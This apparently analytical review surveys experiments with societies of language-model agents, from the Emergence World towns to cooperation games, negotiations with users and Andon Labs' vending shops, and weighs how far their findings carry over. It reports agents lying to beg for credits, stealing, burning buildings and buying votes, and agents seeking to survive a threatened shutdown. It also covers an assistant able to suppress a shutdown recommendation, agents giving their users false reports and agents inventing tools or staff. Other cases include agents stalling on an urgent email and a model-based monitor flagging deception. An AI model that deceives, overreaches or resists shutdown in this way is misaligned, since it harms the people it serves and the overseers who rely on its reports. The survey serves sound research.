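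Violence can't kill agents directly, because they die only from lack of energy or by a vote. Theft and arson may still have hastened the Grok town's end, since they take away credits and close buildings. The logs from its first day show a chain of reprisals. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, who punched back within the minute. About an hour later Flora, the resource strategist, threatened Anchor and then robbed it, and Anchor threatened Flora with a bounty. Five agents had committed offences by the end of the day.

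### How far the designers wrote the crimes

Agents could punch, steal and burn only because Akkil and colleagues had given them tools for it, to create moral dilemmas. Each tool carries a warning that the act is criminal. Agents did not have to use the tools, and none in the Claude town did. But the instructions were not neutral. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy the need for influence, though the next sentence states that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommends "physical confrontations" to create real stakes, and the intelligence specialist's includes the advice "Take what you can".

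Some of the crimes follow these texts closely. Anchor's role description begins by calling complacency the enemy, and when Anchor hit Blackbox it shouted "punch the complacency out!" Flora, whose job was to punish inaction and reward impact, justified its threat by complaining about "stagnant pitches". Much of this may be agents acting out a part. But the residents of the Claude town had the same parts and committed no crimes, so the models differ in how they handle a prompt that both tempts them to commit crimes and forbids it. A shop's agent will rarely have a tool for arson or a job description that recommends confrontation, so we can infer little from this finding about how often it would misbehave.

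The same caution applies to the laws, because although the agents drafted and passed them, much of the content was in the text they started with. Flora proposed the Claude town's "Inaction Tax" on the first day, and Flora's role description calls for taxes and for an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. Anchor proposed that all public research claims must be testable, but the designers' constitution already required a verifiable artefact for any discovery to be recognised.

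### Votes and lies in the Claude town

Agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures on their first day. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, although they had been asked in the prompt not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues treat an approval rate above 85% as rubber-stamping.

The voting rules partly explain the 98% agreement. A proposal passed once 70% of the ten residents supported it, and the proposer counted automatically, so it needed only six other votes. Proposals received 5.7 votes on average, close to the six needed. If voting closed once a proposal had enough support, up to three residents who disliked it may never have voted, and the true level of agreement could have been lower. The constitution also made voting a duty, so high turnout is weak evidence that agents will take part in collective decisions when they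 don't have to.

Lying was harder to measure than crime because no dedicated tool call recorded it. Akkil and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag possible deception. They checked each flag against the credit ledger, the votes and the action log. Typically, an agent begged for money by telling one resident after another that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the ledger showed unspent credits. In the Grok town, for example, Mira (the behaviour analyst) asked for one credit to save its life while holding about 15.

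The Claude town had 18 confirmed cases of this kind, more than any other town. Another 11 flags concerned two experiments in which residents spread false claims to see whether others would check them. Akkil and colleagues left these out of the 18 and say that whether to count them depends on the definition.

The Claude town had 18 confirmed lies but no crimes, so a count of crimes can miss misconduct entirely. The 18 lies are weak evidence that the Claude agents were the worst liars. One false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five lies, and all 29 flags in that town came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also ran for nearly four times as long as the Grok agents, who told four confirmed lies in four days. That is one a day, against 1.2 a day in the Claude town.

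It is also unclear whether the agents knew that lying was against the rules. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions when they describe the set-up, but they define their measure of deception as covering acts that break no explicit rule. The prohibitions they reprint cover violence, theft and arson.

The automatic classifier did badly without the audit. Of its 81 flags across all towns, the audit confirmed 39 as lies and rejected 14. Another 11 were declared experiments, and the remaining 17 were claims that the records could not settle. Some of the rejected flags were on agents who had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. In the mixed town, the classifier flagged Claude agents four times, each time for openly offering credits for a vote, which may be bad conduct but isn't a lie. The classifier must also have missed some cases, because it saw at most 300 characters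 of detail per action and failed on several whole batches.

Even the audited cases may include honest mistakes. One confirmed piece of misinformation in the mixed town was a claim about a new resident named Lux, who did not exist. But the town hall had marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, and the survivors had published a welcome letter, so an agent that talked about Lux after that may have believed the official record.

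Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the audit found no completed bribes and only two vote deals that went through in any form, and in one of those the recipient gave the credits back. Counting offers would therefore greatly overstate how much vote-buying and bribery took place.

The lies also make the evidence on cooperation less reliable. One of the study's economic measures is the number of credits that agents voluntarily give each other, which includes credits sent to a neighbour who is only pretending to be dying. Agents gave 0.81 credits per agent per day in the Claude town, 1.40 in the Gemini town and 4.44 in the mixed town. By this measure, the crime-ridden Gemini town was more generous than the peaceful Claude town.

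### The claim of drift in the mixed town

Akkil and colleagues base their main argument about safety on the mixed town, where three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on GPT-5-mini and two on Claude. They compare each model's share of offending actions there with its share in the town where every agent ran on that model.

| Model | Offences in the mixed town | Share of actions, mixed town | Share of actions, own town |
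|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 agents) | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok (3 agents) | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (2 agents) | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude (2 agents) | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences, and the third, Anchor, committed three. Offences made up between 0.6% and 7.8% of each agent's actions, a far wider spread than the 1.1-point gap between the two towns. Three agents are too few to show whether the mixed company reduced offending by the Gemini agents at all.

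The Claude result attracted the most attention. In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues write that a safe agent "can 'learn' unsafe norms from its peers" in order to compete or survive. Their evidence is three acts out of 8,168, all by Kade, the risk researcher. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade sent Flora a threat and then stole from it twice. Only the two thefts are crimes under the study's definition, which covers punches, thefts and arson.

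Kade's clean record over 1,826 actions in the Claude town is weak evidence. If its chance of offending per action had been the same in both towns, at three in 4,122, it would still have had a 26% chance of committing no offence there. The three acts were one outburst, and counting them as one event raises that chance to 64%. The absence of crime among all ten agents in the Claude town is stronger evidence. But no one there had set fire to anybody's home, so the comparison mixes the effect of living among other models with the effect of being attacked by one.

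The episode also doesn't fit the definition of drift, which requires gradual change. Kade retaliated against the agent that had wronged it and, judging by the counts, then stopped. If it had picked up the town's habits, we would expect thefts from uninvolved residents, or more thefts over time. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived through the same fires and committed no offence in about 4,050 actions. On day 12 it published a statistical analysis of violence in the town, with four predictions for others to check. It also built a brick monument to the dead.

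The Grok result is much stronger, although it drew less comment. At the Grok town's rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 offences. They committed ten, nine of them by Blackbox. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but two things besides the change of neighbours may have contributed. First, in the Grok town, Grok also played the mediator told to provoke conflict and the strategist told to destabilise rivals, whereas Gemini played both roles in the mixed town. A fairer test would compare only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, the three roles that Grok played in both towns. Second, the Grok town used a version of the model without extended reasoning, whereas the model in the mixed town is listed only as "grok-4-1-fast". That may be an abbreviation, but if the mixed town used the reasoning version, the model changed as well as the neighbours.

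Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to "normative suppression" by a majority that rarely offended, but a difference in retaliation would produce the same numbers. In the Grok town, agents hit back when punched, and each reprisal gave someone a reason for the next. Claude and GPT-5-mini agents seldom hit back, so a punch among them may not have led to further punches. Grok agents may therefore have been reacting to what their neighbours did to them rather than absorbing their neighbours' standards. Counting unprovoked offences could distinguish the two explanations, and the logs that Akkil and colleagues have released might make that possible. Either way, how often Grok agents offended probably depended on who lived around them, which is the study's best support for a claim about direction.

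Crime in the mixed town levelled off in the second week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the residents may have developed some restraint. The blog post gives a simpler reason, that seven of the ten had died. According to SAN, an American news site, the residents also voted on a proposal to delete Flora and Mira permanently, and Mira voted for it. Flora and Mira had committed 91% of the offences, so with them dead or facing deletion, crime would have levelled off even if no resident had become more restrained.

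### Counts that don't agree

The blog post reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent totals 237. The breakdown lists 24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 other acts, and none of these categories accounts for the missing 115. The other acts include at least one threat that the stated definition excludes. The classifier's raw output is 600 because it also counts attempts and boasts. The 237 is the better figure for comparing agents because it links crimes to named agents, but it is also open to doubt. The same paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. It also reports 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town but assigns ten to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which makes 13.

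Press accounts also contain errors. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributes the 683 crimes to the ten Gemini agents in one paragraph and to a single agent in another. SAN reports that Claude agents began stealing energy to survive, but Kade stole credits from one resident after a series of fires.

### What one town per model can show

Akkil and colleagues' case against exam-style tests doesn't depend on any of these numbers. A test with one agent cannot reveal an agent provoking another, or a failure to coordinate. They conclude that safety testing should cover the whole deployed system, including the other agents and the environment, in a mixture like the one it will meet in use. This is a sound argument for testing groups, but it doesn't show that a town of ten agents with a mediator who stirs up conflict resembles the mixture that a customer-service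 agent will meet.

The towns in the study are also single examples. Akkil and colleagues found that each town's overall character was consistent across repeated runs, but they don't report the spread between runs, so readers can't tell how much of a difference between two towns is due to chance. To save money, they used the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of the models, and they warn that the flagship versions may behave differently. They present their observations as illustrations and say they are not drawing causal conclusions about the models.

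Elsewhere they go further, writing that the outcomes cluster around a few distinct types, with little in between, and that a town's type is nearly fixed within a week. But the study has five towns and gives each its own label, so the results show no clusters. They assigned the labels themselves, and one doesn't match their own criteria. They describe the GPT-5-mini town as dysfunctional, a category that requires an intact population, although all ten of its residents had died. To support the claim about early prediction, the study would need many towns per model, some of which start alike and end differently.

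Belinda Chiera, an AI researcher at Adelaide University, told Live Science that the study makes a strong case against relying on short tests, because they reveal too little about drift and long-term instability. She added that open-ended worlds make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. She sees Emergence World as a way to "stress-test a possibility space" rather than a forecast. Evidence that a behavior can occur is useful for this kind of testing, since an operator who learns that an agent may beg for money it doesn't need can check its own agents for that without knowing how common it is.

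Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway, warned against "overinterpreting single runs". In his view, long tests become science only once researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the turning points they find. So far Emergence AI has made some progress on reproducing and disturbing them.

### A second run with newer models

The company published the results of a second experiment in September 2026. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the researchers ran eight towns of ten agents for 16 days. Seven towns used one model each, and the eighth used a mixture. Four of the seven used newer models from the first run's four makers (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and the other three used Qwen 3.7 Max, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers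 in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, probably because he left out the mixed one.

The Grok town died out on the fourth day again, this time on a newer model. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. The repeat makes it less likely that the first collapse was an accident, but it doesn't show whether Grok models cooperate badly in general or just cope badly with this energy system. GPT-5-mini agents had also died within a week, but within four months a town on GPT-5.5 lasted the full run, so the earlier collapse reflected a small, cheap model rather than OpenAI's models in general.

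The researchers also subjected the towns to phishing attacks, misinformation and a false rumour that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. Barkley reports that agents accepted false claims from one another without checking them, voted to "kill" a resident, and looked for ways to survive deletion when they thought a shutdown was coming. Their gullibility is more informative than their attempts to survive, since nothing in an agent's role requires it to be gullible. The attempts to survive are less surprising because the prompt in the first run told every agent that its ultimate goal was to live and thrive. If the second run kept that line, agents that tried to stay alive were following instructions.

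Most of the coverage was about language. Agents coined expressions that other agents adopted and outsiders found hard to follow. "Cold hands" came to mean independent reviewers, and agents in the Mistral town used "ledger remembers who", a reminder that past acts will count against you, nearly 5,000 times. This is closer to drift than anything in the first run, because the change built up over the run with no new instructions. A plausible explanation is that each agent's prompt includes summaries of its earlier conversations, at least in the first run's software, so a phrase that catches on keeps coming back.

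La Nación reports that nearly 55% of messages were unintelligible in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. The Insider, a Russian outlet whose reporters read the full study, gives 40%, 35% and 30%. The higher figures may be peaks and the lower ones averages over the run. Other language models, not human readers, scored the messages by judging whether a technically trained observer could recover the general sense. The first run's classifier was often wrong, so these figures need a human check before anyone relies on them.

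Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, told reporters that there was clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent, according to Actualno. But the study includes a warning, reported by The Insider, that shared jargon alone does not prove intentional concealment. Close-knit human groups also develop jargon, and an agent that pays for every word it generates has a reason to be brief.

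Andrea Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, draws on twenty years of research into how groups settle on shared words. He stresses that nobody had instructed the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. He also points to a case outside game worlds, in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating found a shared message board this summer and developed their own shorthand and rules to coordinate their work there. The claim that groups of agents can form their own conventions unprompted therefore has support from outside the simulated towns.

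## Controlled experiments that change one condition at a time

Researchers can run a small, simple game many times and change only one feature, such as whether agents can vote on a rule. These experiments can therefore support claims about the direction of an effect, which a single 15-day town can't. Most of the experiments below used only three to ten runs per setting, so they can detect large effects but will miss many small ones.

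### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents learn to be generous to partners who may never repay them. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds of the donor game. In each round, the software pairs donors with recipients, and each donor decides how much to give up. The recipient gets twice that amount, so the group grows richer the more its members give, but each donor keeps the most by giving nothing. Before deciding, donors see how much their recipient gave the last time it was a donor, how much the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

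After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own, and join them for the next generation. The generations are a simple stand-in for companies releasing one version of an AI system after another. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations and repeated the process five times for each of three models.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over time, those of GPT-4o agents became less generous, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no overall trend. The chart of average final resources runs up to 6,000 units for Claude and 40 for GPT-4o. Because this comparison is between models, it supports at most a ranking of them, and none of the three is current.

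The experiment also had a version in which agents could spend resources to punish one another. Claude societies used this option to cooperate even more, but the other two models gained nothing from it. Results also varied widely among Claude runs and among Gemini runs, even when only the random seed changed. Newcomers copy the survivors, so a small early difference in generosity can grow with every generation.

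### Votes and imitation at a shared lake

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, removed parts of a simulated society to see which ones kept it alive. The agents fish in a lake. After each round the stock S that is left grows by

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where K is the most fish the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. If K is 100 and r is 0.2, a stock of 50 grows by 5, but a stock of 10 grows by only 1.8, so a group that has overfished recovers slowly. Each agent eats a fixed amount every round. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

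The agents can pay to punish others. They can also see how well some others did and imitate them, and each round they propose rules in plain language and vote on one. Gupta and colleagues didn't tell the agents how actions lead to payoffs, because a model that recognises a standard game may simply recall the known solution.

They then switched off imitation, voting or both for groups of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. They ran each version 180 times, with ten runs for each combination of the three models, two growth rates and three mixtures of starting attitudes. The table shows how many rounds the groups survived on average.

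| | No vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Imitation | 17.6 | about 23 |

The 23 is calculated from the other three figures and the overall average of 21.0. The published significance tests appear to compare each version with the average of all runs, including its own, so the four averages are easier to interpret than the tests.

Voting on a rule made groups last about 11 rounds longer when agents could not imitate each other and about five rounds longer when they could. Imitation extended a group's survival by one round without a vote and shortened it by about four with one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copy short-term winners, and the agent with the largest catch today may be the one emptying the lake. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. When groups could vote but not imitate, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds and the other two models averaged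 32.3.

The effect of agents' starting beliefs depended on the size of the model and how fast the fish grew back. Gupta and colleagues gave each agent an opening belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and compared seven models. When fish grew back slowly, groups of larger models lasted longer if they began with altruistic beliefs, while groups of smaller models failed early whatever their beliefs. When fish grew back quickly, smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved, though many studies count such restraint as cooperation.

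### One sentence about the goal

In *The Energy Society*, agents pay for their own thinking. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five small open models together for 30 rounds. Generating T tokens costs a model of size S (in billions of parameters)

0.015 × T × √S

units of energy, so 10,000 tokens cost the smallest models 300 and the largest 450. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units for answering an easy, medium or hard multiple-choice question, and an agent without energy shuts down until another donates some. Each setting had five runs, all with the same five sets of questions.

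The main manipulation was a change to one sentence in the prompt. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated. When told to maximise the total energy of all agents, four of the five donated, and one spent 29% of its actions on donations. Most donations went to the two largest models, which therefore stayed active longer (19 rounds instead of 14, and 10 instead of 5). But donating caused two of the smallest donors, which had never shut down under the selfish goal, to shut down in some runs.

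Donations disappeared under both goals when Hansen and colleagues made a token cost the same for every model. The change also cut the price to half its previous level for the smallest models and a third for the largest, and no agent shut down or needed rescuing. It is therefore unclear whether equal prices or lower prices ended the donations, but the result does suggest that these agents donated to rescue others rather than out of a general habit of sharing. If gifts in Emergence World work the same way, a high rate of giving there may mean that many residents are close to death, or claim to be.

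Other changes affected competence more than generosity. Without a round of recommendations before each decision, agents picked the same question as another agent about 21 times per run, compared with 13 under the selfish goal and 9 under the shared one. Without memory, the share of hard questions they attempted rose from under 40% to over 55%, apparently because they couldn't remember failing. When agents could sabotage a question at little loss to themselves, one agent did so four times across all runs.

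### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Games like these usually build in one reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several in *CoopEval*, using four games in which everyone gains if all players cooperate, but each player is tempted to defect. They told every agent to maximise its own points. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every possible combination of players played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

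With repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round. With reputation, each agent gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. With mediation, agents can hand their decision to a third party with a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone has delegated and defecting otherwise. With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what each player does, and the software enforces them. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

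The scores run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
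| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation, so the gaps come from how the models play. The gap between repetition and reputation matters most for applying the results to the real economy, because agents in an open market may mostly meet strangers, and scores fell by almost half or more when partners changed. Even this comparison favors reputation, because every record was accurate and no agent could change its name.

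Some of the behaviour doesn't fit the theory. Under reputation, agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Reputation also worked better when the game was likely to end sooner, which should have made cheating more attractive. The condition for honesty in repeated games predicts when cooperation is possible, but it poorly predicted how much these models would cooperate.

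Model rankings depended on the mechanism. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most of the six models under repetition and contracts, and the least under reputation. GPT-4o, the least generous model in the donor game study, was the only model in *CoopEval* that cooperated about half the time without any mechanism. The two studies compared GPT-4o with different models, but its results are still hard to reconcile with a general ranking of models by cooperativeness.

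### Negotiating with and without a user

None of these agents worked for anyone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act for a user. Two agents running on the same model negotiated, for example over the price of a bicycle. In one setting, the agent read its user's preferences in its prompt and bargained alone. In the other, one agent could consult its user privately and needed that user's consent to the deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user. The experiment covered seven games and eight recent models, with 100 runs for each combination of game, model and setting, or 11,200 in total.

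Pan and colleagues also tried a user who gave advice only at the start and one who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and flagged misconduct.

| User | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the other side | Misconduct towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6% of agents | impossible |
| Passive | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
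| Advises at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

The payout rose with the amount of advice. Misconduct rose even when the user contributed nothing. In one run with a passive user, the agent said it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, so the agents weren't lying to get better deals.

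"Misconduct" is a strong word for some of these cases. The most common offence against the other side was a false statement about the negotiation, such as claiming that an offer had gone up by $1,000 when it had gone up by $200, and this could be confusion. Negotiations with a user also last longer, which gives agents more chances to make mistakes, but length explained only about a third of the increase. Adding a user also changes two things at once, because the agent gains someone to report to and has to find out the preferences by asking.

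Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in half of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. With an active user, Haiku's payout in a negotiation over a service contract rose by 38% and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 23%. In two games where players divide several kinds of goods, the payout hardly changed overall. Agents misbehaved more with a user present, which complicates the earlier argument that supervision limits drift. A principal may keep an agent on course and still receive false reports from it, and researchers can't observe either effect in a town without principals.

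### Twelve factors in 628,653 samples

The UK AI Security Institute ran by far the largest of these experiments, testing single agents instead of groups. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) placed 23 models in 11 situations where they could do something their users wouldn't want. For example, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and at random, including whether the prompt gave the agent a goal, whether humans would review its actions, and how much irrelevant text surrounded the task.

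The experiments measured each factor by how much it changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. An odds ratio of 2:1 means roughly a rise from 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The odds ratio suits rare behaviour better than a difference in percentage points, and it is the right measure for claims about whether a factor makes the behaviour more or less likely.

The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and humans' goals, telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult. When a goal or goal conflict had a significant effect on a model in a given situation, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Telling agents that humans would review their actions had weaker and less consistent effects. Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything also mattered little, which Järviniemi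 and colleagues interpret as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. This is a problem for predictions that assume agents weigh gains and losses.

Irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on it in Google's and had mixed effects in OpenAI's. The wording of the tags in which models wrote their reasoning made very little difference.

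Two features of the design limit how far these results transfer. The behaviour was so rare that the first versions of the situations typically produced none, and the researchers changed the situations until the behaviour appeared. They tested each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors to avoid favouring any one explanation, but the final situations are still unusual. Some of the behaviour counted as unsanctioned was also harmless. When goals conflicted, recent Claude models often failed to send an urgent email the user had asked for because they stopped to ask for clarification.

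### Agents that recognise the experiment

An experiment that changes only one feature can still measure the wrong thing. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked 42 simulations of human groups for six weaknesses: identical agents, no real interaction, no lasting memory, prompts that encode the outcome, agents that can recognise the experiment, and no comparison with real human data. They could assess 34 of the studies, and only three, including Smallville, avoided all six.

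The simplest problem is prompts that already contain the outcome being studied. One study of how fake news spreads told its agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". If the group's beliefs then harden, the result shows only that the model follows instructions. Zhou and colleagues counted 65.3% of prompts as controlling the agents too tightly. The Energy Society comes close to this problem because its shared goal practically invites agents to help each other, but nobody told them to donate, or to save their donations for agents that had shut down.

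Recognition is harder to avoid because classic experiments are in the training data. Zhou and colleagues showed each study's instructions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked them to guess its purpose. They guessed correctly in 47.6% of cases. A model that can guess a study's purpose when asked may not think about it while playing, so this figure measures how recognisable the studies are, not how much recognition changed their results. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most famous experiments, so modern models that defect in it after being told to maximise their own points may be giving the textbook answer. An agent dealing with a supplier may not recognise the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

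Zhou and colleagues tested whether the weaknesses matter by repeating five published experiments with all six corrected. They report that the original effects often vanished or reversed, including messages becoming distorted as agents pass them on and social networks settling into stable patterns of friends and enemies. Because they corrected all six weaknesses at once, the experiments show that the design mattered but not which correction made the difference.

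Some of this criticism does not apply to deployed agents. Identical agents are a flaw in a model of a human town, but a firm may well run a thousand copies of one agent, which makes the copies realistic. Leading prompts and games the model can recognise remain a problem whether the results are applied to people or to deployed agents.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* found that agreement with human data can mislead. The researchers placed agents in the same networks as the participants of a large human experiment and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. On a grid of 625 players, the Llama 4 agents cooperated in 29% of rounds on average, compared with 37% for the humans. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled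 off.

Cooperation rates varied much more among the humans than among the agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. A human two standard deviations above the average cooperated in about 71% of rounds, and the equivalent agent in 43%. A policy that relies on a generous minority to set an example could therefore work among the humans but fail among the agents, which have almost no such minority. The difference in spread was smaller in a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. The second-best model, Qwen3-32B, also produced too little variation between agents.

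### Which effects hold and which flip

The table sorts the main effects by whether they kept their direction when the model changed.

| Change | Effect | Across models |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent a goal, or one that conflicts with humans' goals | More unsanctioned behaviour | Held in 92% of significant cases, 23 models |
| Adding repetition, mediation or contracts | Higher payoffs | Held for all six models |
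| Asking for the group's total instead of one's own | Donations to agents in need | Held for four of five small models |
| Adding an active user | More misconduct towards the other side | Rose for seven of eight models, fell for one |
| Allowing costly punishment | More cooperation | Only one of three models |
| Letting agents vote on a rule, without imitation | Longer survival on average | Strong for two models, weak for GPT-4o |
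| Starting with altruistic beliefs | Longer or shorter survival | Depended on the model's size and the growth rate |
| Adding irrelevant text | More or less unsanctioned behaviour | Depended on the provider |

The effects that held mostly come from an explicit goal or a rule the software enforces. The effects that reversed usually require agents to work out what a social situation calls for, and models do this differently. A finding that an explicit rule changes behaviour is therefore more likely to transfer to the real economy than a finding that agents developed a norm by watching one another, although software doesn't automatically enforce real contracts.

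There is much less evidence on whether results hold when prompts are reworded. Järviniemi and colleagues systematically varied the wording of several instructions, while the group experiments above mostly compared single versions of each prompt. Hansen and colleagues warn that different phrasing could change their agents' behaviour a lot. Their result on donations depends on one sentence, so a sensible next test would be to reword that sentence in ten ways and see whether the agents still rescue each other.

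## The same work done in simulation and for real

Controlled experiments compare one simulation with another, so they can't show what happens when agents leave the simulation. A few companies have had agents do similar work in simulation and in the real world. Their evidence covers shopkeeping, second-hand trading and ordinary ChatGPT conversations. None of it involves a large society of agents, but it is the most direct evidence on whether behaviour in simulation carries over to the real world.

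### A vending machine in software

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the AI safety company Andon Labs, created *Vending-Bench* (2025) to measure how well agents handle a long-running job. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The individual tasks are easy, but Backlund and Petersson found that agents often got worse at them as a run went on.

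At every step the model receives the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, according to the technology news site The Decoder. To remember anything older, the agent has to save it in a notepad, a table of labelled values or a searchable database. It can email suppliers, look up products, and check its stock and cash. A sub-agent does physical jobs such as filling the machine.

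The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, above the human baseline of $844.05. But results varied a lot between runs of the same model. Every model had some runs that went off course, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and agents rarely recovered. Someone who owns one shop gets only one run, so the average makes the model look safer than it is.

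The simulated customers in this first version only decided whether to buy. They could not haggle or write to the agent.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Andon Labs and Anthropic then set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a newer model than the one that won the simulation, ran the shop under the name Claudius. The agent chose the products and prices and talked on Slack with customers, who were all Anthropic employees.

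The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that for a time Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get it free.

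Customers talked Claudius into worse deals. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes that it then priced below cost. It also handed out discount codes and gave away goods. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius said it would abolish the codes, but brought them back within days.

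This shop was only partly real, because Claudius's email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. The suppliers were therefore friendlier than in most businesses, and the main difference from the simulation was the customers. The model, the tools and the range of goods also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that customers were a large part of the problem.

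Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) supports that explanation with a larger sample of seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. Andon Labs blames weak planning and judgment, and the agents' tendency to please customers at the expense of profit. Developers train these models to be helpful chatbots, and customers took advantage of that. At every site, people usually tried to trick the agent several times a day.

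In one case a vending machine agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought 1,000 of these credits, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill out of his $50,000 balance. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Altogether it promised goods that would have cost about $493,345, for $40 of revenue. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent sought advice from Andon Labs and cancelled the orders. A simulation could include customers like these, but only if its designers anticipated such requests.

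Because the agent could cancel, the mistake cost almost nothing. A human reviewer also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a customer who pretended to have $1 million. The shops are therefore good evidence of what agents attempt, but they understate what a business would lose if it had to honour its promises.

Agents also lied to customers. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and invented the tool's name and inputs when an Andon Labs employee asked for details. Another, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, made up a four-person pricing team, though its reasoning shows that it knew it had no names to give. Nearly all the deception Andon Labs found involved inventing something to please a customer. In Emergence World, the typical lie was a plea for credits from an agent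 that had plenty. The kind of lie depended on what each setting rewarded.

### Better tools, new colleagues and tired customers

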